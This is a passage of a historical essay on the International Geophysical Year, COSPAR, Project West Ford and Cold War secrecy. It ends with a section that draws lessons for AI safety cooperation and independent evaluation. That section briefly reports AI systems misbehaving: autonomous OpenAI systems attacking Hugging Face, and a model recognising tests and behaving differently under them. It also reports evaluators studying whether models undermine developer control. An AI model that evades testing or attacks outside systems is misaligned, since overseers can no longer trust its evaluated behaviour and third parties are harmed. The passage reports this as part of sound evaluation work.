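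*COSPAR, a young 60-year old space research organisation* (Fellous and Tinjod, 2018) describes COSPAR as an independent forum outside the United Nations, and United Nations staff found it useful for that reason. In March 1959, one official suggested that the Secretary-General consult COSPAR, because the Soviet Academy belonged to it and might help despite the boycott. The Secretary-General did use COSPAR's experts for his report.

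### Launch reports and borrowed rockets

COSPAR began with working groups on tracking, experiments and data. It could build on the IGY's reporting rules, which by then required a launching country to announce a satellite within 24 hours and publish full scientific reports within a year. The announcement had to include when and where the satellite reached orbital speed, and the weight of each separate object in orbit. These details came close to revealing secrets of the launch vehicle, because one of the objects was usually its empty last stage. COSPAR's data committee made its own recommendations on reporting satellites and extended them to space probes.

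COSPAR's finance committee recommended keeping the World Data Centers for rockets and satellites. It thought the centers could practicably store only processed data, not copies of all the raw data. A foreign scientist could therefore read another group's results but might not be able to recalculate them. At The Hague, a Dutch reporter questioned the Soviet Union's willingness to supply data, and Fedorov replied that it had kept all its agreements. The agreements left so much to the launching country that his claim was hard to dispute.

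COSPAR's most visible work was its symposia, which began at Nice in January 1960. It also planned "Rocket Weeks", in which several countries would fire sounding rockets during the same few days. In November 1960, Porter called in Van Allen, Herbert Friedman and others to discuss what else COSPAR could do. The minutes survive as the Space Science Board's *Meeting on COSPAR's Future Program* (1960).

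On 14 March 1959, the last day of the meeting at The Hague, Porter wrote to COSPAR's president, the Dutch astronomer Hendrik van de Hulst, that the United States would launch "suitable and worthy experiments" by foreign scientists. Most other countries could not launch their own. NASA would carry single instruments or a whole payload of 100 to 300 pounds, in an orbit 200 to 2,000 miles up. Porter expected a complete payload to take up to two years to prepare.

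In the *Formal offer of international co-operation by the USA through COSPAR*, published in 1986, Porter sets out three ways for a foreign scientist to take part. Preferably, the scientist would come to an American laboratory to build, calibrate and install the instrument. Otherwise, an American could represent the scientist. As a last resort, the scientist could send a finished "black box", though Porter doubted that this would usually be practical. In each case foreigners would learn what an instrument needed to survive a launch but would not need to know how the rocket worked, so the offer could be generous without changing the rules on secrecy.

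Britain responded first. *Exploring the Unknown* (Logsdon, Day and Launius, 1996) lists a report on technical talks with the United States from 25 June to 3 July 1959. The talks led to Ariel 1, an American-built satellite with British instruments, which NASA launched on 26 April 1962. The offer had been made at COSPAR, but NASA and the British ran the project themselves. NASA preferred direct arrangements in which each country paid its own costs. By 1962 it had joint projects with 34 countries.

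NASA's cooperation with the Soviet Union was much more limited. Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged letters on the subject in March 1962, and Blagonravov then met NASA's deputy administrator, Hugh Dryden. According to *The Partnership*, a history of a later joint flight, Blagonravov thought current programs were "too far along to permit coordination" but that future ones might not be. The two men planned to meet again at either COSPAR's session in Washington that spring or a United Nations meeting. COSPAR gave them a place to talk without a special summit, but it had no authority over what they agreed.

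### The copper needles

Some military experiments affected other scientists' work whether or not those scientists had agreed to cooperate. For Project West Ford, the Lincoln Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted to put a belt of tiny copper wires around the Earth. Barentine (2025), in *‘Setting Fire to the Last Forest’*, calls the belt an "artificial ionosphere". The real ionosphere reflects long-distance radio signals, but solar storms and nuclear explosions can disrupt it. A wire reflects radio waves best when it is about half a wavelength long. West Ford used a frequency of about 8,000 megahertz, which has a wavelength of about 3.75 centimeters, so each wire needed to be a little under 2 centimeters long.

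Astronomers feared that the wires would scatter sunlight and radio noise into their telescopes. While the project was still classified, Lloyd Berkner reported that the planned test was acceptable but that larger belts could cause considerable interference with radio astronomy. A committee of the National Academy's Space Science Board, under Porter, recommended declassifying the whole project and publicizing it as a scientific experiment. Declassification would have let outsiders check the calculations, but the description was only partly true, because the wires were intended for military communication even if they might also teach scientists something.

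The international unions of astronomers and radio scientists protested. The United States went ahead after President Kennedy's science advisers concluded that the wires would not interfere with observations. On 21 October 1961 a military satellite, Midas IV, carried 75 pounds of them into orbit. The wires never formed a belt. The Harvard Crimson's *MIT Scientists Fail to Observe Wires* (1961) reported that two weeks after the launch the laboratory could not tell whether they had even left their container.

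Bernard Lovell, who directed the Jodrell Bank radio telescope in England, objected that West Ford was a military communications scheme, not a scientific experiment. He also represented radio scientists on COSPAR (URSI, 1958). But COSPAR had no vote on the launch, so he could only protest.

A second attempt succeeded in May 1963. Physics Today's *Project West Ford* (1964) reports that more than 400 million wires spread out over several weeks in a polar orbit 2,000 miles up. The Space Science Board found that the wires had not interfered with optical or radio astronomy. Both the board and the experiment were American, but Soviet scientists did not refute the analyses behind this conclusion.

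The result confirmed the American calculations for one thin belt but did not settle Berkner's concern about larger ones, which remained possible for some time. In May 1965 the Defense Science Board's *West Ford Communication Techniques* still compared the method's cost and potential with those of competing systems.

### Starfish and the limits of consultation

The dispute over West Ford led the International Council of Scientific Unions to ask COSPAR in 1961 to examine proposed experiments that might harm other research and to give scientists and governments quantitative studies. In the spring of 1962 COSPAR set up a Consultative Group on Potentially Harmful Effects of Space Experiments under the Indian physicist Vikram Sarabhai. It had American and Soviet members and several from other countries. *Scientists Set Up 'Watchdog' Group* (Press, 1962) listed some of its concerns, including West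 Ford's copper wires, the contamination of other planets by microbes from Earth, and excessive use of sodium vapor in atmospheric research.

The group was about two months old when the United States carried out the Starfish test on 9 July 1962, exploding a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 kilometers above Johnston Island in the Pacific. The bomb was roughly a thousand times as powerful as an Argus bomb, and some of the electrons it released stayed trapped for years. The electrons damaged the solar cells of satellites that passed through them, including Ariel 1, which the United States had launched for Britain less than three months earlier.

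Sarabhai's group studied the effects of high-altitude explosions but could not prevent the tests. It had no right to see military plans, and its advice did not bind anyone. Governments ended such tests with the treaty of August 1963, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The group could not keep its subject out of politics either. At a United Nations meeting in May 1963, Blagonravov attacked the United States over West Ford and its high-altitude nuclear tests, and proposed asking COSPAR to study such experiments. American officials thought this cynical, because the Soviet Union had tested bombs too and Soviet members rarely came to the group's meetings. Blagonravov's complaint about Starfish was still fair. But the Soviet members' poor attendance suggests that their government valued the group more as a way to embarrass the United States than as a source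 of scientific advice.

The group did better at protecting Mars. It warned in a statement circulated by COSPAR that a flyby probe might accidentally hit and contaminate the planet, and it urged countries to share their sterilization methods. In 1969 COSPAR reaffirmed the aim of keeping the chance of contaminating a planet at or below one in a thousand over 20 years of exploration. Its members expected about 100 missions in that time, so each could contribute an average risk of only one in 100,000. The United States described in detail how it cleaned its spacecraft, but the Soviet Union said only that it would decontaminate its own. Other scientists had to trust that it did so, even though one careless mission could spoil the search for life for everyone.

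### What outlasted the Year

COSPAR kept the parts of the IGY that had worked without much trust between governments. Its members were still academies, its rules were still voluntary, and scientists still met to present finished results. Some of those results came from secret or military events. Yuri Galperin, who had interpreted for Van Allen in Moscow, used two Soviet satellites to measure electrons from the Starfish nuclear test. He told Walsh that he took time to understand the data, presented the main results at an open conference in 1965, and had no difficulty publishing them. In 1967 he reported on the subject at a COSPAR conference in London.

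COSPAR did much less to open up what governments wanted to keep secret. Its charter left rockets out, and Van Allen still had to ask for a Soviet telemetry code by private telegram four months after the first symposium. Barentine concludes that the West Ford dispute influenced the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which requires a government to consult others before an experiment that it believes could harm their work in space. Like the Consultative Group, the treaty depends on the launching government to disclose its plans. Sarabhai's group could debate West Ford because the United States had made the project public. If the group had existed in 1958, it could not have examined Argus, which was secret.

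## How far national security shaped the Year

Argus, Corona and the R-7 were secret because they involved bombs, cameras and missiles. Most IGY scientists worked with none of these. They recorded the weather, earthquakes or the Earth's magnetism at more than 2,400 stations. Historians disagree about how much can be learned about the rest of the Year from the history of the satellite.

The American budget makes satellites look central to the Year. According to a February 1958 report on the IGY by the brokerage firm Merrill Lynch, quoted by Walsh, half of the $39 million Congress had granted was for rockets and satellites. Vanguard alone was expected to cost far more than the whole grant, so most of its money had to come from elsewhere. Satellites look like a minor part of the Year if one counts stations instead, since most stations had nothing to do with them.

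### The overflight policy and its reach

The case for a hidden agenda began when McDougall, in *The Heavens and the Earth*, revealed the overflight policy. Some of the best evidence is that Quarles held back the Air Force's satellite so that a scientific one would fly first. Hall calls the civilian and military space programs "opposite sides of the same coin". He adds that secrecy obscured the policy even from many people directly involved. If he is right, the fact that so few of them ever mentioned overflight is only weak evidence against a hidden agenda.

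McDougall's own argument is broader than this and mainly concerns technocracy, by which he means a state that organizes science and industry to produce new technology for its own purposes. He thinks the Soviet Union had long been one, and he asks whether the space race would turn the United States into another. He also describes the first satellites as "peaceful contributions" to the IGY.

Later historians have mostly argued about how far down the government the policy had influence. Michael Neufeld accepts that it strongly influenced Quarles and the officials above him, including the President, but finds little or no evidence that it affected the choice of Vanguard. Dwayne Day's research also confirmed the policy, but historians still dispute how much it influenced the decision to approve a satellite. The general idea did not stay secret for long. By February 1958 Merrill Lynch's analysts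 were telling investors that satellites could develop into reconnaissance vehicles.

The order of events also shows that the overflight policy explains the government's agreement to a satellite much better than the scientists' request for one. CSAGI recommended satellites four months before the Killian panel reported. According to minutes printed with Hall's essay, the US National Committee then had members of its rocket panel and executive committee study whether a satellite was feasible. The executive committee unanimously approved a program and a policy statement at its meeting of 8–10 March 1955. The National Security Council did not take up the subject until May.

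### Prestige, propaganda and idealism

Kenneth Osgood, who has written on Eisenhower's use of propaganda, gives more weight to prestige and psychological warfare. These motives can explain why officials supported the IGY before it included a satellite. On 20 April 1954 Robert Murphy, the Deputy Under Secretary of State, wrote to the National Science Foundation that the IGY suited American foreign policy. In the letter, which Walsh found in Van Allen's papers, Murphy mentioned practical benefits to navigation, communication and commerce. He also called scientists "an important and influential element of society" and thought their cooperation could improve relations between countries. The State Department seems to have valued foreign scientists' goodwill as well as their data.

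Prestige also gave the government a reason to be open. In February 1958 political scientists at Rand advised the National Security Council to keep the American space program open, peaceful and scientific, and to publicize its activities "according, first and foremost, to the effect on the US international position". *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of space in American foreign policy, quotes this advice but argues that idealism mattered too. It counts American leadership in the IGY among the results of an older belief that space travel could unite humanity.

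Most of the evidence for this idealism dates from after Sputnik. John McConnell, a peace activist in North Carolina, campaigned for a satellite with flashing panels called the Star of Hope. Eleanor Roosevelt and Wernher von Braun supported him, but the White House showed little interest. His campaign is good evidence of what some Americans hoped for in 1957, but not of why officials had backed the IGY three years earlier. Idealism is also hard to distinguish from concern for appearances, because officials who wanted space research to be peaceful would have given much the same advice as those who only wanted it to look peaceful.

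### A field the military already paid for

Berkner's biographer Allan Needell and others doubt that science and security were separate enough for one to have simply used the other. American geophysics after 1945 depended heavily on military money and equipment. On this view, any large program in the field would have served the armed services, whether or not anyone planned it.

Quarles made the Pentagon's interest explicit on 19 March 1954, more than a year before the satellite policy. The National Science Foundation was asking federal agencies to comment on the American plans for the IGY, and Quarles wrote to the director of the Bureau of the Budget that a worldwide study of the atmosphere would yield information "of value to our national defense problems". He particularly wanted better predictions of weather and radio conditions and more knowledge of the upper atmosphere. He wrote that this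 would require studying the ionosphere, the aurora, magnetism, solar activity, cosmic rays and winds, subjects that made up much of the IGY's original program. Two months later a Defense Department committee noted that only the department's laboratories and their contractors could carry out the rocket work.

The letter proves that a senior official saw military value in the IGY before the satellite was part of it, but not that the Pentagon designed the program. Quarles claimed a "definite interest" only in certain elements, and he was writing to the office that reviewed spending, where any supporter of a program had reason to stress its uses.

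Korsmo traces the military connection further back, to the Research and Development Board, which coordinated the armed services' research after the war through panels of officers and civilian scientists. Korsmo calls the Board an "incubator" for the IGY because its panels had looked into every topic of the Year five to ten years earlier, and many of their members later joined IGY committees. In late 1950, for example, a panel on radio antennas recommended a chain of stations near 75 degrees west, from Canada down the west coast of South America, to fill gaps in knowledge of the ionosphere. Within two years the IGY's planners had added two more chains, through Europe and the Far East. The Board's committees also divided research on ice between the services, and after a long argument they gave sea ice to the Navy and snow and permafrost on land to the Army.

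Civilians sat on these panels, so scientists could persuade officers that a subject was worth studying as easily as the reverse. Berkner had proposed the Year several months before the antenna panel reported, so the panel did not inspire it. Korsmo finds it hard to separate national interests from scientific ones, which puts her closer to Needell than to historians who see the IGY mainly as the scientists' own initiative. But she also describes the satellite programs as a step toward partly demilitarizing science, because governments had agreed to take part in an open, civilian program.

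### Lloyd Berkner's two careers

Berkner was the Board's executive secretary from 1946. He also advised the State Department on top-secret psychological warfare and favored using international scientific meetings to learn what scientists in the Eastern bloc knew. Needell's biography, which draws on recently declassified papers, surprised people who had worked with him. According to Korsmo, more than one IGY participant admitted having had no idea what Berkner was doing.

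In 1949 the National Security Council made the State Department responsible for collecting basic scientific information abroad, and the Secretary of State asked Berkner to study the department's role in science. Lexow's *The Science Attaché Program*, a 1966 article in the CIA's journal, describes the report Berkner's committee submitted in April 1950, the month of the dinner at Van Allen's house. The report, *Science and Foreign Relations*, recommended a science office in Washington and science attachés in about fifteen embassies in noncommunist countries. The attachés would report on foreign research, help American scientists and advise on policy. A classified annex dealt with intelligence, for which the attachés would be chiefly responsible.

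In *Scientific Internationalism, Scientific Intelligence, Or Both?*, Wolfe (2019) describes a more troubling proposal in the annex, to gather intelligence through American scientists without their knowledge. She concludes that the American commitment to international science was "never primarily about scientific values" and served anticommunism. Her evidence is strong on what foreign policy officials wanted but weaker on Berkner's reasons for proposing a polar year, which neither she nor Lexow connects with the annex. In Korsmo's account, Berkner wanted the government to rely on scientists rather than scientists to rely on the government, and he may have accepted intelligence work as a way to gain influence.

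Berkner's actions over Antarctica are clearer. In October 1954 Soviet delegates told CSAGI that they hoped to send an expedition there. CSAGI had called for as many countries as possible to take part, but the American government wanted to keep the Soviet Union off the continent. Berkner, the vice-president of CSAGI, had put himself in charge of its Antarctic planning. Bulkeley shows that he worked with the Operations Coordinating Board, one of Eisenhower's main bodies for Cold War policy, on a plan to fill every gap in the Antarctic network before the Soviet Academy could formally announce an expedition. CSAGI would have had to notify all the national committees of a meeting, so in February 1955 Berkner tried to have Georges Laclavère, the general secretary of the international union of geodesy and geophysics, call one in Paris under the union's name. Only the eight committees that had already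 announced their plans were to be invited.

Laclavère was away in Assam and did not see the full proposal until April. By then he also had to consider future dealings with the Soviet Academy, which had recently joined his union. On 10 June he sent the papers for the meeting to the geophysicist Vladimir Belousov. Belousov reached Paris on the third day of the meeting, after the Americans had promised two extra stations, one of them on a stretch of coast that the Soviet Academy had offered to occupy. He reluctantly accepted sites in the interior instead, and the first Soviet expedition arrived in January 1956.

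In this episode, a Cold War aim influenced who was invited to a planning meeting and where the United States promised to put stations, even though missiles and satellites were not involved. Bulkeley's research generally supports the view that scientists improvised much of the IGY, but here the improvising scientist was carrying out his government's policy. The policy failed, and Soviet scientists stayed in Antarctica. The IGY provided a framework for negotiating the Antarctic Treaty, which reserves the continent for peaceful purposes.

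### Scientists as sources of intelligence

The attachés that Berkner had recommended contributed very little to intelligence during the IGY. The State Department sent the first ones in 1951, then cut the program to save money. In 1955 a government commission publicly recommended that the CIA take over collecting scientific intelligence and appoint the attachés. Eminent scientists became harder to recruit because they feared that a link to spying would damage their careers. By 1956 no attachés were left, and the department appointed new ones only in 1958. Lexow complains that attachés tended to serve other scientists and sent many reports of no intelligence value. One spent all his time helping American and local researchers. Lexow judged the program by what it gave the CIA, so he may undervalue its other work, but he had no obvious reason to understate its value to intelligence.

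The CIA could also question scientists who traveled. In September 1959, soon after Van Allen's trip to Moscow, a man named Scott Cohen left him a note and ten typed questions about the "scope and quality" of cosmic-ray research in communist countries. Cohen asked him to consider the questions when writing his trip report, not to write a separate secret one, so an ordinary academic document could also provide intelligence. Similar visitors came about once a year for the next four or five years. According to Walsh, Van Allen presumed that Cohen was from the CIA and helped willingly. He was therefore not one of the unwitting sources that Wolfe describes, although his Soviet hosts presumably did not know that his impressions might reach the CIA.

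Herbert Friedman also knew he was helping naval intelligence when he lent it the Geiger tubes he had bought in Leningrad. But he had bought them on his own initiative, and he worked for a Navy laboratory, so questions on his return were hardly surprising. These two cases show how intelligence officers used scientists' travel, but not how often they did so, and the approaches to Van Allen came after the IGY had ended.

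Walsh concludes that Van Allen and his Soviet colleagues put science above politics. Van Allen's conduct suggests that he saw no conflict between sharing results with Soviet scientists and describing those scientists to his government.

Soviet visitors also attracted attention. In an Australian archive, Bulkeley found an unsigned but well-informed intelligence report on Belousov. It used American spellings and probably dated from his tour of North American research institutes in 1957.

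### The Soviet side

Soviet scientists had more to fear from their own state. In March 1949 Stalin presided over a Politburo meeting on geology, prompted partly by fears that information about uranium was leaving the country. At least four geologists died in the purge that followed. Belousov was reprimanded for citing foreign authorities on a par with Soviet ones, and he temporarily lost his university lectureship. Five years later he led the delegation that brought the Soviet Union into the IGY. A. S. Monin, a trained meteorologist working for the Communist Party's Central Committee, went with him, probably for political reasons.

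Yuri Galperin remembered being free to publish results unconnected with weapons, and told Walsh that he had considered the censorship "normal in the time of cold war". But someone who accepts such rules as normal may not notice what they keep him from attempting. Galperin also recalled that Soviet scientists had avoided citing foreign work until the mid-1950s.

Control extended to fields unrelated to rockets. On 10 March 1958 the Soviet IGY committee's oceanographers discussed whether foreigners could see all the measurements they sent to the World Data Center in Moscow. They decided to keep everything there but to handle IGY data separately from observations made under the Five-Year Plan, which were not to go abroad. A foreign scientist's access to a measurement could therefore depend on which program had paid for it, even if the measurement contained nothing sensitive.

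Within those limits, the Soviet Union supplied a great deal of data. An American survey in May 1959 rated its data flow above the world average in several fields. But the Moscow center's own tally in 1960 listed no rocket or satellite data sent or received.

Secrecy does not explain every gap. The same survey called Soviet data on auroras and glaciers weak, but about 50 Soviet stations, many of them in the Arctic, had not been ready on time. Some institute directors had spent IGY money on other things. In late 1957 a report on the delays blamed the government for breaking a financial promise and Party officials for not appreciating the risk to national prestige. If Soviet leaders had valued the whole IGY as propaganda, they would probably have made sure the stations opened.

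### Where the historians really differ

Much of the disagreement arises because historians are describing different parts of the IGY. Hall's "stalking horse", for example, is the satellite, not the Year as a whole. Security helped decide whether the United States would launch a satellite and what it would say about the rocket. Security affected most ground stations mainly through military funding and logistics, and there is little evidence that it changed what an ordinary magnetic observatory measured or reported. Antarctica and gravity are important exceptions. The passages still missing from NSC 5520 and the Killian panel's working papers could show whether officials saw the rest of the IGY as more than a convenient sponsor. Full Defense Department accounts would show which sciences depended most on military support.

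Historians also differ over whether to judge the IGY by its sponsors' motives or by its effects. Van Allen told Walsh that competition with the Soviet Union had given his group its chance, although the science was "totally independent". Needell could accept that competition gave the group its chance but question whether the science was independent, since military money affected which opportunities existed. Any files of the Research and Development Board that are still classified might show which measurements officers asked for and whether scientists changed their plans to provide them, though archives cannot settle whether a discovery made with an Army rocket counts as military science.

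The disputed question of whether the scientists were used or were knowing partners has no single answer, because they did not all know the same things. Van Allen and Berkner knowingly helped their government. The US National Committee's minutes contain no sign that its members were told about the overflight policy, and the foreign geodesists who sent gravity data to Ohio State could not have learned the Air Force's priorities from the contract. The CIA's records of its interviews with returning scientists would show how common Van Allen's experience was. KGB files might do the same for Soviet delegates. Bulkeley did much of his work in the Academy's archives, which would not necessarily contain the delegates' reports to the security services.

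Berkner's secret consulting files could matter most. He persuaded his colleagues to propose a satellite in October 1954, apparently before the government had any plan to use one as a legal precedent. If the files showed that he already knew reconnaissance planners wanted such a precedent, historians could no longer say that the scientists had proposed a satellite first and for their own reasons.

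## What the record implies for joint research on dual-use AI

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) face a problem like the one that faced satellite scientists in 1957. Many of them want to work with colleagues in a rival country or company, but the technology they study has military uses and its owners keep much of it secret. An AI model is a program that a developer trains on large amounts of data. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help a company repair them or help an attacker exploit them. American and Chinese researchers still collaborate more than those of any other two countries, including on AI safety, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

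### Which topics rivals might share

Bucknall and colleagues consider what a state risks when it works with a rival on a research topic. The work might make the most advanced AI systems everywhere more capable, or it might mainly help the rival catch up. It might expose secrets, such as the weak points of a country's computer networks. The rival might also use the project to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. They assess four areas of research for these risks.

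| Area | Why rivals might safely share it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it | It can be limited to claims that all parties already know | Inspectors may learn about hardware and security |
| Protocols: common procedures, such as rules for reporting accidents | They put existing knowledge in order | States may push standards that favor their own companies |
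| Infrastructure: shared computers and research software | Some testing software reveals nothing sensitive | A partner may use it to build stronger systems, or tamper with it |
| Evaluations: tests of what a system can do | Many subjects, such as false or biased answers, are not sensitive | Tests of weapons skills may expose secret knowledge |

They judge verification and protocols easier for rivals to share than the other two, though they don't advise against trying all four.

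Safety can be hard to separate from capability. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it to give the kind of answer they prefer. The method was meant to make models safer, but it can also make them perform better. Evaluators also look for ways to get the best performance out of a model, because they need to know how much harm it could do. One technique, telling the model to "think step by step", improved results on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products. Geodesists had a similar difficulty, since more accurate measurements of the Earth's shape also helped to aim missiles.

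Scientists from both countries have agreed on a list of topics at meetings in Singapore. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part in the first meeting, in April 2025, which produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). The second, in May 2026, drew people from 13 countries, and the contributors to its report included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. That report, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "area of mutual interest" for research that competitors can share while giving up little, and compares it to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange. Its first example is risk thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer should take precautions.

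They use broader topic categories than Bucknall and colleagues do, and they make an exception for "sensitive intellectual property", which could include much of what a safety researcher would most like to see.

### Publishing the payload and classifying the launcher

Paragraph 9 of NSC 5520 made the satellite public and kept the means of launching it secret. This was practical because a scientist could use a satellite's readings without knowing how the rocket worked, and a description of a Geiger counter did not help anyone build a missile.

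AI companies do something similar when they let customers use a model online but don't reveal how they trained it. The Chinese government has proposed a comparable division in its export rules. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that on 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry published draft controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would apply when a company deploys abroad a model that contains restricted technology, but not when foreigners use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface.

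According to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026), the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. It could restrict models with certain world-leading abilities or at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that a developer adjusts during training.

Technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt. This is realistic, because a government cannot recall a paper that foreigners have read. But someone with a new, unpublished safety method would still have to find out whether it contained restricted technology before sending it to a foreign colleague. The exemption might encourage laboratories to publish sooner, or officials to review papers before publication.

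The satellite rule carries over poorly to AI models themselves, because an attacker would have had little use for an IGY satellite but might do a great deal of damage with a finished model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department was treating even the use of a model as a security matter, though it later lifted the restrictions.

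Some developers go further than online access and let anyone download a model's parameters. Outsiders can then study the model closely, but they can also remove its safeguards. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that such models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

The division works better when the published work is a safety tool. The British government's AI Safety Institute and a Singaporean foundation each released software for testing models, and an international network of such institutes used both in a joint trial. Bucknall and colleagues think that such general testing software probably exposes no secrets. They also suggest that rivals could agree on a standard for protecting a model's parameters from theft while keeping their own defenses confidential. In both cases, as with the satellite, one side can use what the other publishes without learning how its rival builds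 its most powerful technology.

### Sharing results and keeping the raw data

The IGY's rules let the group that launched a rocket control the release of its raw data. Scientists still learned a lot from one another's finished results, partly because they could check those results with their own instruments, as they did for the radiation belts and the Earth's flattening.

The closest practice in AI is the risk report, in which a company describes the dangers of its models and explains why it considers them acceptable. Anthropic's report of August 2026 had a public version and a private one, which the company showed to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. One subject was how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. Anthropic told the public that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of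 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

The public statement matched the company's best estimate but left out how uncertain that estimate was and how close it was to the limit. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

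Independent checking helped the IGY, and it is also possible for published AI safety methods, which other researchers can test on their own models. But when only one company has a model, nobody else can repeat the measurements behind claims about it, so readers must rely on the company or on a reviewer who has seen the evidence.

The reviewer may not be able to pass that evidence on. When METR wrote its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. METR also printed a table of the important evidence it could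 and could not discuss.

The arrangement is better than the secrecy around Argus in that METR's readers know roughly what is missing, whereas foreign scientists didn't know that anything was. Readers still have to trust METR about what the missing material shows.

Scientific reviews avoid the difficulty because they work mainly from published research, so nobody has to reveal secrets to take part. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has both Western and Chinese contributors, including Andrew Yao of Shanghai, and 29 governments back the series. But if companies publish too little about their newest models, such a review will have the same gaps.

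### Putting the work under a civilian body

NASA and COSPAR, both civilian organizations, followed the IGY. NASA had its own budget and a legal duty to publish, while COSPAR had little authority but brought rival countries' scientists together. The Singapore meetings resemble COSPAR, since their participants discuss research but cannot compel anyone to act. AI has no close counterpart to NASA. Several governments have founded AI safety institutes, but private companies own the leading models and employ most of the people who understand them. Chatham House, a British policy institute, discusses a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many countries share. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that states could jointly run computers for safety research. Either project would give public scientists some equipment of their own, but not access to companies' unreleased models.

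A neutral organization can sometimes get that access without owning anything. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models in early 2026. METR wanted to assess whether AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, might act against the companies using them. It reported that, except where noted, the companies made no redactions that mattered to its conclusions. Four competitors therefore gave one outsider secrets they would not have given one another. CSAGI never had a comparable role, because neither government would have let it inspect a missile.

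Independence also requires money. In September 2026 Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models, and each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company would prefer pooled or government money. Until such funding exists, an evaluator may hesitate to criticize the company that pays it.

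A civilian organization can also lend credibility to something it does not control, as NASA did when it vouched for the U-2. The best protection is a right to contradict the company in public, which METR has some record of using. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) published both its original and its updated opinion and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

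### Letting outsiders observe

Anyone with a suitable radio could track Sputnik without asking permission. Developers train AI models in their own data centers and often use them internally long before release, so outsiders have nothing comparable to track.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model is not enough. It points to an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The behavior arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it. Unlike a satellite, whose orbit is the same whether or not anyone is watching, a model can also recognize a test and behave differently during it. Casper and colleagues report that Apollo saw so many signs of this in Claude 4.6, an Anthropic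 model, that it concluded its tests could not reliably show whether the model shared its developers' aims.

The closest AI practice is therefore to let outsiders work inside the company. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users and some was commercially sensitive. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require redactions.

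A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organizations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR is to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's own tests detect deception and similar behavior. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine their developer's control.

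*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which can be compared with those METR had for its November assessment of Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What the company may redact | Any information that is not public | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable |
| What the evaluator may say about redactions | That they exist, and whether findings depended on them | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |

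Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) quotes critics who say the program falls well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other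 employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The restrictions on conversations matter because an evaluator may not know what to ask for. Evaluators inside an AI company can get an explanation of what they see, unlike the Australians who recorded Sputnik 2, but the company decides how much they see. They are more like the foreign scientists whom the US National Committee wanted to invite to inspect its satellite than like the amateurs who tracked Sputnik from home.

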